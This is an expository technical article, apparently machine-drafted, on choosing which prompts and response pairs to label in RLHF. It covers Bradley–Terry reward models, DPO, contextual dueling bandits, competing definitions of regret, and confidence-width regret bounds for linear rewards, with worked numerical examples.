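# Choosing which responses and prompts to compare in RLHF: methods that minimise regret

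## Human comparisons, reward models and the dueling bandit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. A model that has only been pretrained produces likely continuations of text, based on its training data, and these are often not what someone who typed an instruction wanted. To correct this, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers ask for comparisons because people can often tell which of two responses is better even when they couldn't write an ideal response or give either one a meaningful score.

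RLHF began in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) credits InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, with making it popular. Human labels are expensive, especially in specialist fields, so researchers have studied which comparisons to pay for. Much of this work treats the question as a contextual dueling bandit, a problem from sequential decision theory in which a learner sees a situation, picks two actions and is told only which one won.

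### From choices to a trained policy

Training usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example responses written by people. This model is called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A policy is any rule that assigns a probability to each response $y$ given a prompt $x$, so every language model is a policy. The developers sample responses from the reference policy and show them to labellers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built a reward-model dataset of 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). To speed up the work, they asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

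The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ instead of next-word probabilities. Fitting it requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The reward difference is thus the log odds that a labeller prefers the first response. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Even someone who knew the rewards exactly could not predict every choice. This remaining randomness, called label noise, is different from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and shrinks with more labels. The noise is considerable, as Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with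 each other about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and all labellers shared one reward function, that rate would correspond to a reward difference of about 1.6, with the better response winning 84% of its comparisons. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and some of the disagreement presumably reflects differences of taste, which a single reward function cannot represent.

Developers fit the reward model's parameters $\phi$ by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the log-loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs:

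$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. A pair adds little to the loss when the reward model scores $y_w$ well above $y_l$, and a lot when it scores $y_w$ well below $y_l$.

The last step trains the policy $\pi$ on the fitted reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

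The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference will produce responses that score highly but are of low quality. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues optimised this objective with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and described the training task as a bandit environment, in which the policy receives one prompt, gives one response and receives a reward, and then the episode ends.

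The objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ involves a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula. The method, DPO, therefore needs no separate reward model. It replaces $r_\phi$ in the log-loss with the policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly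 for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

The cancellation in DPO is one case of a general limit on what can be learned from comparisons. Adding any quantity $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to the reward of every response leaves the reward differences within each prompt unchanged. The choice probabilities and the log-loss therefore stay the same, so no number of comparisons could detect the change. The change doesn't matter for training either, because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward and, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their rewards so that the human-written demonstrations scored zero on average.

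Uncertainty about the reward of a single response is therefore a poor guide to what to label. Suppose two reward models both fit the data, and one scores a pair of responses 5 and 4 while the other scores them −2 and −3. Their scores for each response differ by 7, but they make the same prediction about the comparison and lead to the same policy. A label can only reduce uncertainty about the difference between the two rewards. For the same reason, scores cannot be compared across prompts. A score of 4 for a poem and 3 for a piece of code does not mean the poem is the better response.

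### The contextual dueling bandit

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions (or arms) and sees its reward. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2012) studies a version in which the learner picks two of $K$ actions and sees only the noisy result of a duel between them. The motivating example is a search system with several built-in ranking functions. The system mixes the results of two of them on one page, and users' clicks reveal which ranking they prefer, but not how good either one is. The paper assumes that the actions have a fixed order from best to worst and that the chances of winning follow it consistently, which holds under the Bradley–Terry model.

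Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, added the context. At the start of each round the learner sees some information, such as a description of the user, and which action is best may depend on it. The learner now needs a policy and not just a favourite action. RLHF fits this mould closely:

| RLHF | Contextual dueling bandit |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Context |
| Response | Action or arm |
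| Language model | Policy |
| Pair shown to a labeller | Duel |
| Labeller's choice | Result of the duel |

The fit is imperfect. Dudík and colleagues did not assume that a reward underlies the choices, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of users rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no response is best and no reward function can reproduce the majorities. Dudík and colleagues aimed instead for a randomised policy that wins at least half its duels against any rival. Such a policy always exists. Most bandit methods for RLHF are less general because they assume rewards, and therefore a best response to every prompt.

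RLHF also differs from the dueling bandit in its number of actions. Yue and colleagues could list theirs, but a prompt has too many possible responses to list, so a learner in RLHF usually samples a candidate set of $N$ responses from a language model and picks the pair from those. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a dueling bandit gets its labels one round at a time, while RLHF typically learns from a batch of comparisons collected beforehand. The bandit view becomes useful once earlier labels can influence which pair the labellers see next.

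### Passive collection and the label that changes nothing

In most RLHF, developers sample pairs of responses from the language model and send them for comparison without using a reward model to choose them. This is passive collection, which *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) calls passive exploration. The procedure in that paper samples one response, then keeps sampling until it gets a different one. The prompts usually come uniformly at random from a fixed pool. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group at Google DeepMind, includes a large passive baseline. The researchers had the starting model respond twice to each of up to 200,000 prompts, gathered a choice for every pair, and only then fitted a reward model and trained the policy.

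Other pipelines use a fixed rule to choose which responses to compare. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, was built by drawing four responses per prompt at random, having an AI judge score all four, and pairing the best with one of the other three. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules waste labels on trivial comparisons, because they treat every prompt alike regardless of how certain the outcome already is.

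For example, suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. Responses A and B are both correct, but A is short and B is longer. Response C confidently gives the wrong explanation that the sky reflects the sea. Only differences in reward matter, so we can set A's reward to 0. Given the labels gathered so far, B's reward could be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 and, independently, C's could be anywhere between −5 and −1.

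| Pair | Plausible reward difference | Chance that the first response wins | Could a label change which response looks best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | −0.5 to 0.5 | 38% to 62% | Yes |
| C against A | −5 to −1 | 0.7% to 27% | No |
| C against B | −5.5 to −0.5 | 0.4% to 38% | No |

Under both measures, the learner is most uncertain about the comparison of C with B. A rule that picks the most uncertain comparison would request that label, but it would be wasted because C loses to both A and B whether its reward is −5 or −1. Only a comparison of A with B helps determine which response the model should give.

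A reward model is plausible if it is consistent with the comparisons seen so far. A response is plausibly optimal if at least one plausible reward model ranks it first among the responses to its prompt. A and B are plausibly optimal, but C is not. A response stops being plausibly optimal once every plausible reward model ranks some other response above it, and that other response can differ between models.

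The phrase comes from Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), who applied it to policies in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. In their illustration, a robot with four moves collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know, and it can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Walls leave only two routes that might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn. Lindner and colleagues add that telling plausibly optimal options apart is useful only while their values might differ appreciably. This also applies to the blue sky example, where picking A when B is better loses at most 0.5 in value. Once further labels have reduced that possible loss enough, the learner can stop without knowing which answer is better.

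Yue and colleagues had found the same kind of waste in algorithms that use noisy comparisons to find the largest of a set of items. These algorithms put too much effort into items far from the top. Dwaracherla and colleagues criticise a rule they call infomax, which picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, for a similar reason. It can keep refining its estimate of the reward for a response that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor.

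The example assumes that learning C's reward reveals nothing about anything else. In a real reward model, all prompts and responses share parameters, so a label on C might change how the model scores confident falsehoods and thereby settle a close comparison under another prompt. Labelled pairs can also train the policy directly, as in DPO. Using an AI judge for the labels, Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, such as A and C, produced better fine-tuned models than pairs picked by standard dueling-bandit rules. Choosing pairs to minimise lost reward is therefore a somewhat different aim from choosing them to build a good fine-tuning dataset, even though both start from the same uncertainty estimates.

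### What the learner controls

Methods differ in how much they let the learner decide. Dwaracherla and colleagues draw prompts at random and choose only the pair of responses, which they pick from 100 candidates sampled for each prompt from a small language model, Gemini Nano. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, also choose the prompt, because uniform sampling can miss the few prompts that would teach the reward model most. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, let prompts arrive at random but allow the learner to skip the label when it can already predict the answer well. They count labels separately from regret, roughly the reward lost by not giving the best response, because a poor response adds to regret whether or not anyone labels it.

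A developer with a stored pool of prompts can make all of these decisions. A developer who collects feedback from a chatbot's users has to take each prompt as it comes, and can decide only which two responses to show and whether to ask the user to choose between them.

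## What counts as regret

Regret is the reward lost by giving responses other than the best one. Researchers define it differently depending on which losses they want to count. For example, a chatbot's developer who tries an uncertain response on a user may give that user a bad answer, but nobody relies on the same response when the developer shows it to a paid rater. A learner can do well under one definition and badly under another, so a theorem about regret is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

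### Losses within a pair

Write $\ell_t(y) = \max_{y'} r(x_t,y') - r(x_t,y)$ for the loss from giving response $y$ to the prompt in round $t$. The best response has a loss of zero. A learner that picks the pair $y_t^1, y_t^2$ has two losses, which researchers can combine in several ways:

$$\text{average: } \tfrac12\big(\ell_t(y_t^1)+\ell_t(y_t^2)\big), \qquad \text{better response: } \min\big(\ell_t(y_t^1),\ell_t(y_t^2)\big), \qquad \text{worse response: } \max\big(\ell_t(y_t^1),\ell_t(y_t^2)\big).$$

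Cumulative regret is the sum of the chosen quantity over all $T$ rounds. Most theorems use the average regret of the two responses, including those in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) and *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026). Bandit papers usually call better-response regret "weak regret".

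Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Average regret | Better-response regret | Worse-response regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Showing A twice has zero regret under all of these definitions, but the label is then random and the learner gains no information from it. The definitions differ in how much regret they assign to pairs that do give information. Under better-response regret, any pair that includes A has zero regret, so A with C is as good as A with B, and better than B twice. Average and worse-response regret rank B twice above A with C. They also rank A with B above A with C, which keeps exploration close to the top of the ranking.

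For any pair, better-response regret is at most average regret, average regret is at most worse-response regret, and worse-response regret is at most twice average regret. A bound on average regret therefore bounds all three, up to a factor of two. A bound on better-response regret does not bound the other two, because a learner that always showed A with C would have no better-response regret but an average regret of 0.5 per round.

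In the worst case, the free place in the pair does not make better-response regret much easier to keep low, because the learner still has to find the best response before it can include it. For rewards that are linear in $d$ features of the response, Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) prove in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* that for every learner there is a problem on which its better-response regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{dT}$. The known lower bound for average regret is of the same order.

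Older work on dueling bandits measures regret as the loss in chances of winning, $\tfrac12\big(P(y^*\succ y^1)+P(y^*\succ y^2)-1\big)$, where $y^*$ is the best response. For the pair A and C this is about 0.12. Saha and Gopalan show that their reward-based regret agrees with this measure up to constant factors when rewards are between −1 and 1. With larger reward differences, the winning probability levels off, so the measure barely separates bad responses from terrible ones. If both responses shown have rewards 5 below the best, the regret is 0.493, and if both are 10 below, it is 0.49995.

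Ji and colleagues count only the first response, so their regret is $\sum_t \ell_t(y_t^1)$. They argue that only the response the user selects matters, because users choose the one they prefer from those on offer. But users can also select the second response, so this argument doesn't quite justify the formula. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who sees A and C picks C 27% of the time, so the expected loss from the selected response is 0.27. The formula gives 0 if A comes first and 1 if C does, although the user sees the same two texts either way.

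First-response regret is never lower than better-response regret, so Ji and colleagues' guarantee also covers the better response. It doesn't cover average regret, because their algorithm draws the second response uniformly at random from all possible actions, to serve as a baseline. Some of those actions are poor, so average regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the actions were all possible strings of text, the baseline would nearly always be gibberish. First-response regret makes more sense when the user sees only the first response and someone else compares the two.

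### The loss of the final policy

The suboptimality gap ignores the responses given during learning and measures only the policy $\pi$ that the learner produces at the end. For a policy that gives one response $\pi(x)$ to each prompt, the loss can be an average over prompts from a distribution $\rho$ or the loss at the worst prompt:

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\max_y r(x,y) - r(x,\pi(x))\Big], \qquad \text{Gap}_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \max_x\Big[\max_y r(x,y) - r(x,\pi(x))\Big].$$

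Das and colleagues use the worst-prompt gap, as do Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*. This measure is stricter than the average gap. A policy that answers 999 prompts perfectly and falls short by 2 on another has an average gap of 0.002 and a worst-prompt gap of 2. The choice of measure affects what counts as a failure. In Das and colleagues' hard case for uniform prompt sampling, the gap is large at only one of many prompts, so the average gap is close to zero.

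A developer who knows which prompts users will send has good reason to care about the average loss, since users might never send the worst prompt. The worst-prompt gap limits the average loss however often each prompt in the training pool comes up, but it doesn't limit the loss on prompts outside the pool, which users often send.

A learner with low cumulative regret can produce a good final policy. Suppose prompts are drawn independently from $\rho$. After $T$ rounds, the learner picks one of those rounds at random, uses its rule from that round to choose two responses, and keeps one by a coin flip. This policy's expected average gap equals the expected cumulative average regret divided by $T$, so a regret of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds gives an expected loss of 0.1 per prompt. The conversion doesn't work for better-response regret, because the learner may not know which response is better.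 It also doesn't bound the gap on the worst prompt.

A learner could show poor responses throughout data collection and still end with an excellent policy. Dudík and colleagues therefore distinguish two learning problems. In explore-then-exploit, the learner experiments for a fixed number of rounds and only its final policy is evaluated. In the fully online problem, every duel adds to regret.

### Regret with a KL penalty

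Let $J_\beta(\pi)$ be the KL-penalised objective from the previous section, computed with the true reward, and $\pi^*_\beta$ the policy that maximises it. KL-regularised regret is the shortfall $J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi)$. Substituting the earlier formula for the reward in terms of the optimal policy gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

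KL-regularised regret is defined for a policy rather than a single response, because the KL penalty depends on the probabilities that the policy gives to all responses. Cumulative KL-regularised regret therefore adds up the shortfalls of the policies that the learner uses in each round.

In the example with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective gives A 46% of the time, B 37% and C 17%. A policy that always gives A has no ordinary regret, but its KL-regularised regret is 0.78, compared with 0.08 for the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives A 88% of the time and B nearly all the rest. The KL-regularised regret is then 0.01 for always giving A and 0.30 for the reference policy.

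Low KL-regularised regret doesn't guarantee a high reward. With $\beta = 1$, even the policy with zero KL-regularised regret earns 0.24 less reward on average than always giving A. Theorems about this kind of regret are easiest to interpret alongside the value of $\beta$, especially since some prove that it grows much more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

### Condorcet and Borda winners

All of these definitions treat the response with the highest reward as the best. If no reward function explains people's choices, the best response must be defined another way. It can be the Condorcet winner, which beats every other response more than half the time, or the Borda winner, which is the response most likely to beat an opponent chosen uniformly at random.

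Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward beats every other response more than half the time and also has the highest average win rate, because a higher reward raises the chance of winning against every opponent. Without that model, the response that beats every other and the response with the highest average win rate can be different. For example, suppose A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B beats C 99% of the time. A beats both of the others more often than not, but B's average win rate is 74%, compared with 51% for A.

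| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average (Borda score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 99% | 74% |
| C | 49% | 1% | – | 25% |

A is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both rivals, but B is the Borda winner by a wide margin. No Bradley–Terry rewards could produce this table. Under that model, if A were slightly better than B, and B beat C 99% of the time, A would beat C slightly more than 99% of the time.

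Das and colleagues state that a Condorcet winner is always a Borda winner, and that their benchmark is therefore stronger than that of Mehta and colleagues. The table contains a counterexample to the first claim. However, Das and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the two winners are the same response, so neither benchmark is stronger in their setting. Mehta and colleagues note that the same responses maximise the Borda score and the reward in their setting too, and they also define the suboptimality gap by reward.

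The difference matters in practice because developers fit Bradley–Terry rewards whether or not preferences follow that model. If labellers compare every pair equally often and the model can give each response its own reward, maximum likelihood makes each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number. A response with a higher fitted reward has more predicted wins, so the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score. In this example, RLHF with many labels spread evenly across pairs would rank B first, even though people prefer A to B.

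A method that chooses its pairs can change this result. If the learner rules out C and uses its remaining labels on A and B, A's fitted reward overtakes B's once the learner has made more than 24 comparisons of A with B for each comparison of either one with C. Selection then changes which response the reward model scores higher, as well as how quickly the model learns. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly point out that a fitted reward model depends on the policy that generated the responses. They propose training a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference directly, which they argue is much less sensitive to how the responses were sampled.

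Borda scores also depend on which responses are in the comparison set. In the previous section's cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of users, so all three have a Borda score of 50%. If we add an exact copy of B, A's score rises to 56% and A becomes the only Borda winner, because two of its three opponents are now responses it beats. Dudík and colleagues object to Borda winners for this reason. This matters for language models because a candidate set can easily contain several near-copies of one response. Choosing opponents uniformly from all possible text would be no better, since almost any sensible response would beat almost every opponent.

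### Regret when preferences form a cycle

When preferences among responses form a cycle, none of those responses is a Condorcet winner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that most theory rules out cycles by assuming that preferences come from rewards. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) cite experiments from 1969 in which people's preferences were intransitive.

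The randomised policy that Dudík and colleagues propose for such cases is called a von Neumann winner. Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the chance that a response from $\pi$ beats a response from $\pi'$. Then

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Munos and colleagues use the same objective to train language models. They call the solution a Nash equilibrium, because if two players each choose a policy and both choose $\pi^*$, neither can do better by switching. In the cycle, the solution is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. If a copy of B is added, B and its copy share B's third, and A and C keep theirs. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner, so in the 51% table the solution is always to give A.

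The natural suboptimality gap for a policy is then the largest margin by which another policy beats it, $\max_{\pi'} P(\pi'\succ\pi) - \tfrac12$. In the cycle, a policy that always gives A has a gap of 1/6, because one that always gives C beats it two thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues' duality gap is twice this gap.

Cumulative regret compares the learner's pairs against a rival, which can be chosen in several ways. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) describes regret against the von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues use the single policy that does best against all the learner's responses over the whole run. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, choose the rival afresh each round to do best against the learner's current probabilities. The next table applies these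 options to the cycle, with the learner either showing two copies of the same response or drawing both at random. Regret is the rival's chance of winning minus its chance of losing, averaged over many rounds.

| What the learner shows | Against the von Neumann winner | Against the best fixed policy | Against the best rival each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A, B and C in turn | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
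| A, B or C at random | 0 | About 0 | 0 |

Regret against the von Neumann winner is too lenient here, because every response ties with an even mixture of the three. Comparing the learner with a fixed rival penalises one that always gives A, but not one that rotates predictably. The per-round measure is zero only if the learner randomises. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that it bounds Dudík and colleagues' measure, up to a term of order $\sqrt{T}$ for a fixed, finite set of policies. This stricter measure also needs a stronger assumption, that one of the learner's candidate preference models is exactly right. Without that assumption, no learner can guarantee that this regret grows more slowly than $T$.

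A KL penalty can be added to the game as well. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the regularised gap, with $\lambda$ as the strength of the penalty, as

$$\max_\mu\Big[\tfrac12 - P(\pi\succ\mu) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. Without it, if the best response appeared twice, any split of probability between the two copies would be an equilibrium.

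Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution can also represent varied tastes better. In their example, three groups of similar size have preferences that combine into a cycle. A small change in the groups' sizes makes a reward-trained policy switch from always giving one response to always giving another, whereas the Nash solution's probabilities change only slightly. This is attractive for questions of taste, but less obviously desirable for questions with a correct answer, where users would gain little from a policy that sometimes gives a different one.

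The policy that wins more comparisons can have the lower average reward even when the Bradley–Terry model is exact, as Munos and colleagues also point out. Suppose one policy always gives a response with reward 1, while another gives a response with reward 20 one time in ten and reward 0 otherwise. The second policy has twice the average reward but loses about 66% of comparisons with the first. Always giving the 20-point response would be best by both measures, so the measures conflict only when training or a KL penalty restricts the available policies.

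### Users, raters and the number of labels

Cumulative regret matters when the learner's responses go to users. Average regret is a reasonable measure if users read both responses and value them equally. Better-response regret suits cases where a user asks for two drafts and can reliably tell which to use. If users might act on either response, as with medical advice, worse-response regret is more appropriate.

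When paid raters see the responses, a bad one harms no user, and only the final policy's gap from the optimum matters. A method designed for low average regret can then be too cautious. As it improves, it increasingly compares the best response with itself, which provides no information, or with others nearly as good. Das and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues design methods for this setting, with a learning phase followed by deployment.

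With paid raters, the main cost depends on the number of labels, or query complexity. Ji and colleagues define $\text{Query}(T)$ as the number of pairs, over $T$ rounds, for which the learner requests a human preference. Some other work includes labels in regret by subtracting a fixed penalty per label from the reward. Setting that penalty requires knowing how much reward a label is worth, which can't be read off Bradley–Terry rewards because they are measured in log odds. $T$ also means different things in different theorems. Das and colleagues' learner requests a label every round, so their $T$ is the labelling budget, whereas Ji and colleagues' $T$ also counts rounds without a label.

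Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction between sample complexity, the number of times the learner acts, and query complexity, the number of times it consults a human. Their method keeps a set of plausible reward functions and requests labels comparing a new response with a fixed baseline only if those functions disagree enough about the comparison. Otherwise it uses the reward they roughly agree on. It has each requested comparison labelled many times to average out noise.

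Counting actions and labels separately doesn't guarantee that the number of labels will be small. For a problem with $S$ situations and $A$ available actions, in the one-step case that resembles RLHF, Wang and colleagues' upper bounds for finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best are roughly $SA/\epsilon^2$ actions taken and $(SA)^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ labels. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into probabilities. The bound on labels is larger, though the method may need fewer of either than the bounds allow.

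It also matters whether a ranking of nine responses, like those Ouyang and colleagues collected, counts as one query or as 36 comparisons. Wang and colleagues prove that ranking $K$ responses together can cut the number of queries by a factor of up to about $K$, under a standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. But their proof relies on a labeller ranking many copies of the same two responses with independent results, which they consider improbable for a real person.

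## Confidence widths and regret bounds for linear rewards

Most regret theorems for contextual dueling bandits assume that rewards are linear. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has $d$ numerical features $\phi(x,y)$, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^\top\theta^*.$$

The learner knows the feature map $\phi$ and estimates the weights $\theta^*$ from comparisons. Das and colleagues suggest building the feature map by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model. The reward can then depend on the text in complicated ways, but the labels only affect the final layer's weights.

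The labeller's choice depends only on the difference between the two responses' features:

$$z=\phi(x,y^1)-\phi(x,y^2),\qquad P(y^1\succ y^2\mid x)=\sigma(z^\top\theta^*).$$

### The design matrix and the width of a comparison

Let $o_s=1$ if the labeller chose the first response in round $s$, and $o_s=0$ otherwise. The learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood, usually with a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on large weights. The fitted weights $\hat\theta$ solve

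$$\sum_s\big(o_s-\sigma(z_s^\top\hat\theta)\big)z_s=\lambda\hat\theta.$$

Without the penalty, this equation may have no solution. For example, if the more detailed response has won every comparison so far, a larger weight on detail always fits the labels better. Earlier algorithms began with a phase of random comparisons to ensure a unique solution. This required features that vary in every direction. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses the penalty instead and drops that requirement.

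How accurate the fit is depends on which feature differences the learner has compared. The design matrix keeps a record of them:

$$V=\lambda I+\sum_s z_sz_s^\top,\qquad w(z)=\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}.$$

The width $w(z)$ shrinks as the learner compares more pairs that differ in the same way as $z$.

For example, suppose responses have two features, detail and formality, and $\lambda=1$. The learner has made 100 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in detail and not at all in formality, so every $z$ is $(1,0)$. Then $V=\mathrm{diag}(101,1)$, and the width is about 0.10 along $(1,0)$ and 1 along $(0,1)$. One more such comparison would barely change either width, but a single comparison between responses that differ by one unit only in formality would reduce the width along $(0,1)$ from 1 to 0.71.

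The best next comparison also depends on the estimated rewards. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.8 for detail and 0.1 for formality, and every true reward difference lies within one width of its estimate. A new prompt has three candidate responses: A with features $(0,0)$, B with $(1,0)$ and C with $(0,1)$.

| Pair | Feature difference | Estimated reward difference | Width | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
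| B minus A | $(1,0)$ | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| C minus A | $(0,1)$ | 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.90 to 1.10 |
| C minus B | $(-1,1)$ | −0.7 | 1.00 | −1.70 to 0.30 |

B is better than A under every plausible reward model, so A can't be the best response. C might still be better than B, so the learner should compare those two. If the weight on detail were 3 instead of 0.8, C would be at least 1.9 worse than B, and this prompt would need no label. The learner would be just as uncertain about formality, but that uncertainty would matter only for prompts whose best responses differ in formality.

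### From widths to a regret bound

The standard proof starts by showing that the true weights probably lie close to the fitted ones. Let $\varepsilon_s=o_s-\sigma(z_s^\top\theta^*)$ be the label noise in round $s$, which averages zero whatever happened in earlier rounds. Rearranging the equation for $\hat\theta$ gives

$$\lambda(\hat\theta-\theta^*)+\sum_s\big[\sigma(z_s^\top\hat\theta)-\sigma(z_s^\top\theta^*)\big]z_s=\sum_s\varepsilon_sz_s-\lambda\theta^*.$$

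Each bracket equals $z_s^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$ times a slope of the logistic curve. If no slope is below $1/\kappa$, the left side is at least $V/\kappa$ times the error in the weights. The noise terms on the right partly cancel, and their sum has a length of only about $\sqrt{d\log T}$ when measured with $V^{-1}$. With high probability, therefore,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_V=\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top V(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\le\gamma,\qquad\gamma\approx\kappa\sqrt{d\log T}.$$

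The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, and each defines a plausible reward model. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the learner has compared often. In the example, where the radius $\gamma$ was 1, it extends 0.1 either way along the detail axis and 1 either way along the formality axis.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on the error in any reward difference:

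$$|z^\top\hat\theta-z^\top\theta^*|\le\gamma\,w(z).$$

The limit holds for all pairs at once, including pairs that the learner has never compared. It therefore remains valid when the learner uses it to choose the next pair.

The width of the pair the learner shows can be used to bound regret. In a rule that Di and colleagues attribute to Saha (2021), the learner keeps every response that no other response confidently beats, then shows the widest pair among them. The set includes every plausibly optimal response, and perhaps a few others, because the learner tests each rival separately. Suppose the learner shows $y$ when $y^*$ is best. Since $y^*$ doesn't confidently beat $y$, its estimated advantage is at most $\gamma$ times the width between them. The estimate can be wrong by the same amount, so the true loss is at most $2\gamma$ times that width. The best response is also in the set, so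 the width between $y^*$ and $y$ is no larger than the width $w_t$ of the pair shown. The average regret in the round is therefore at most $2\gamma w_t$.

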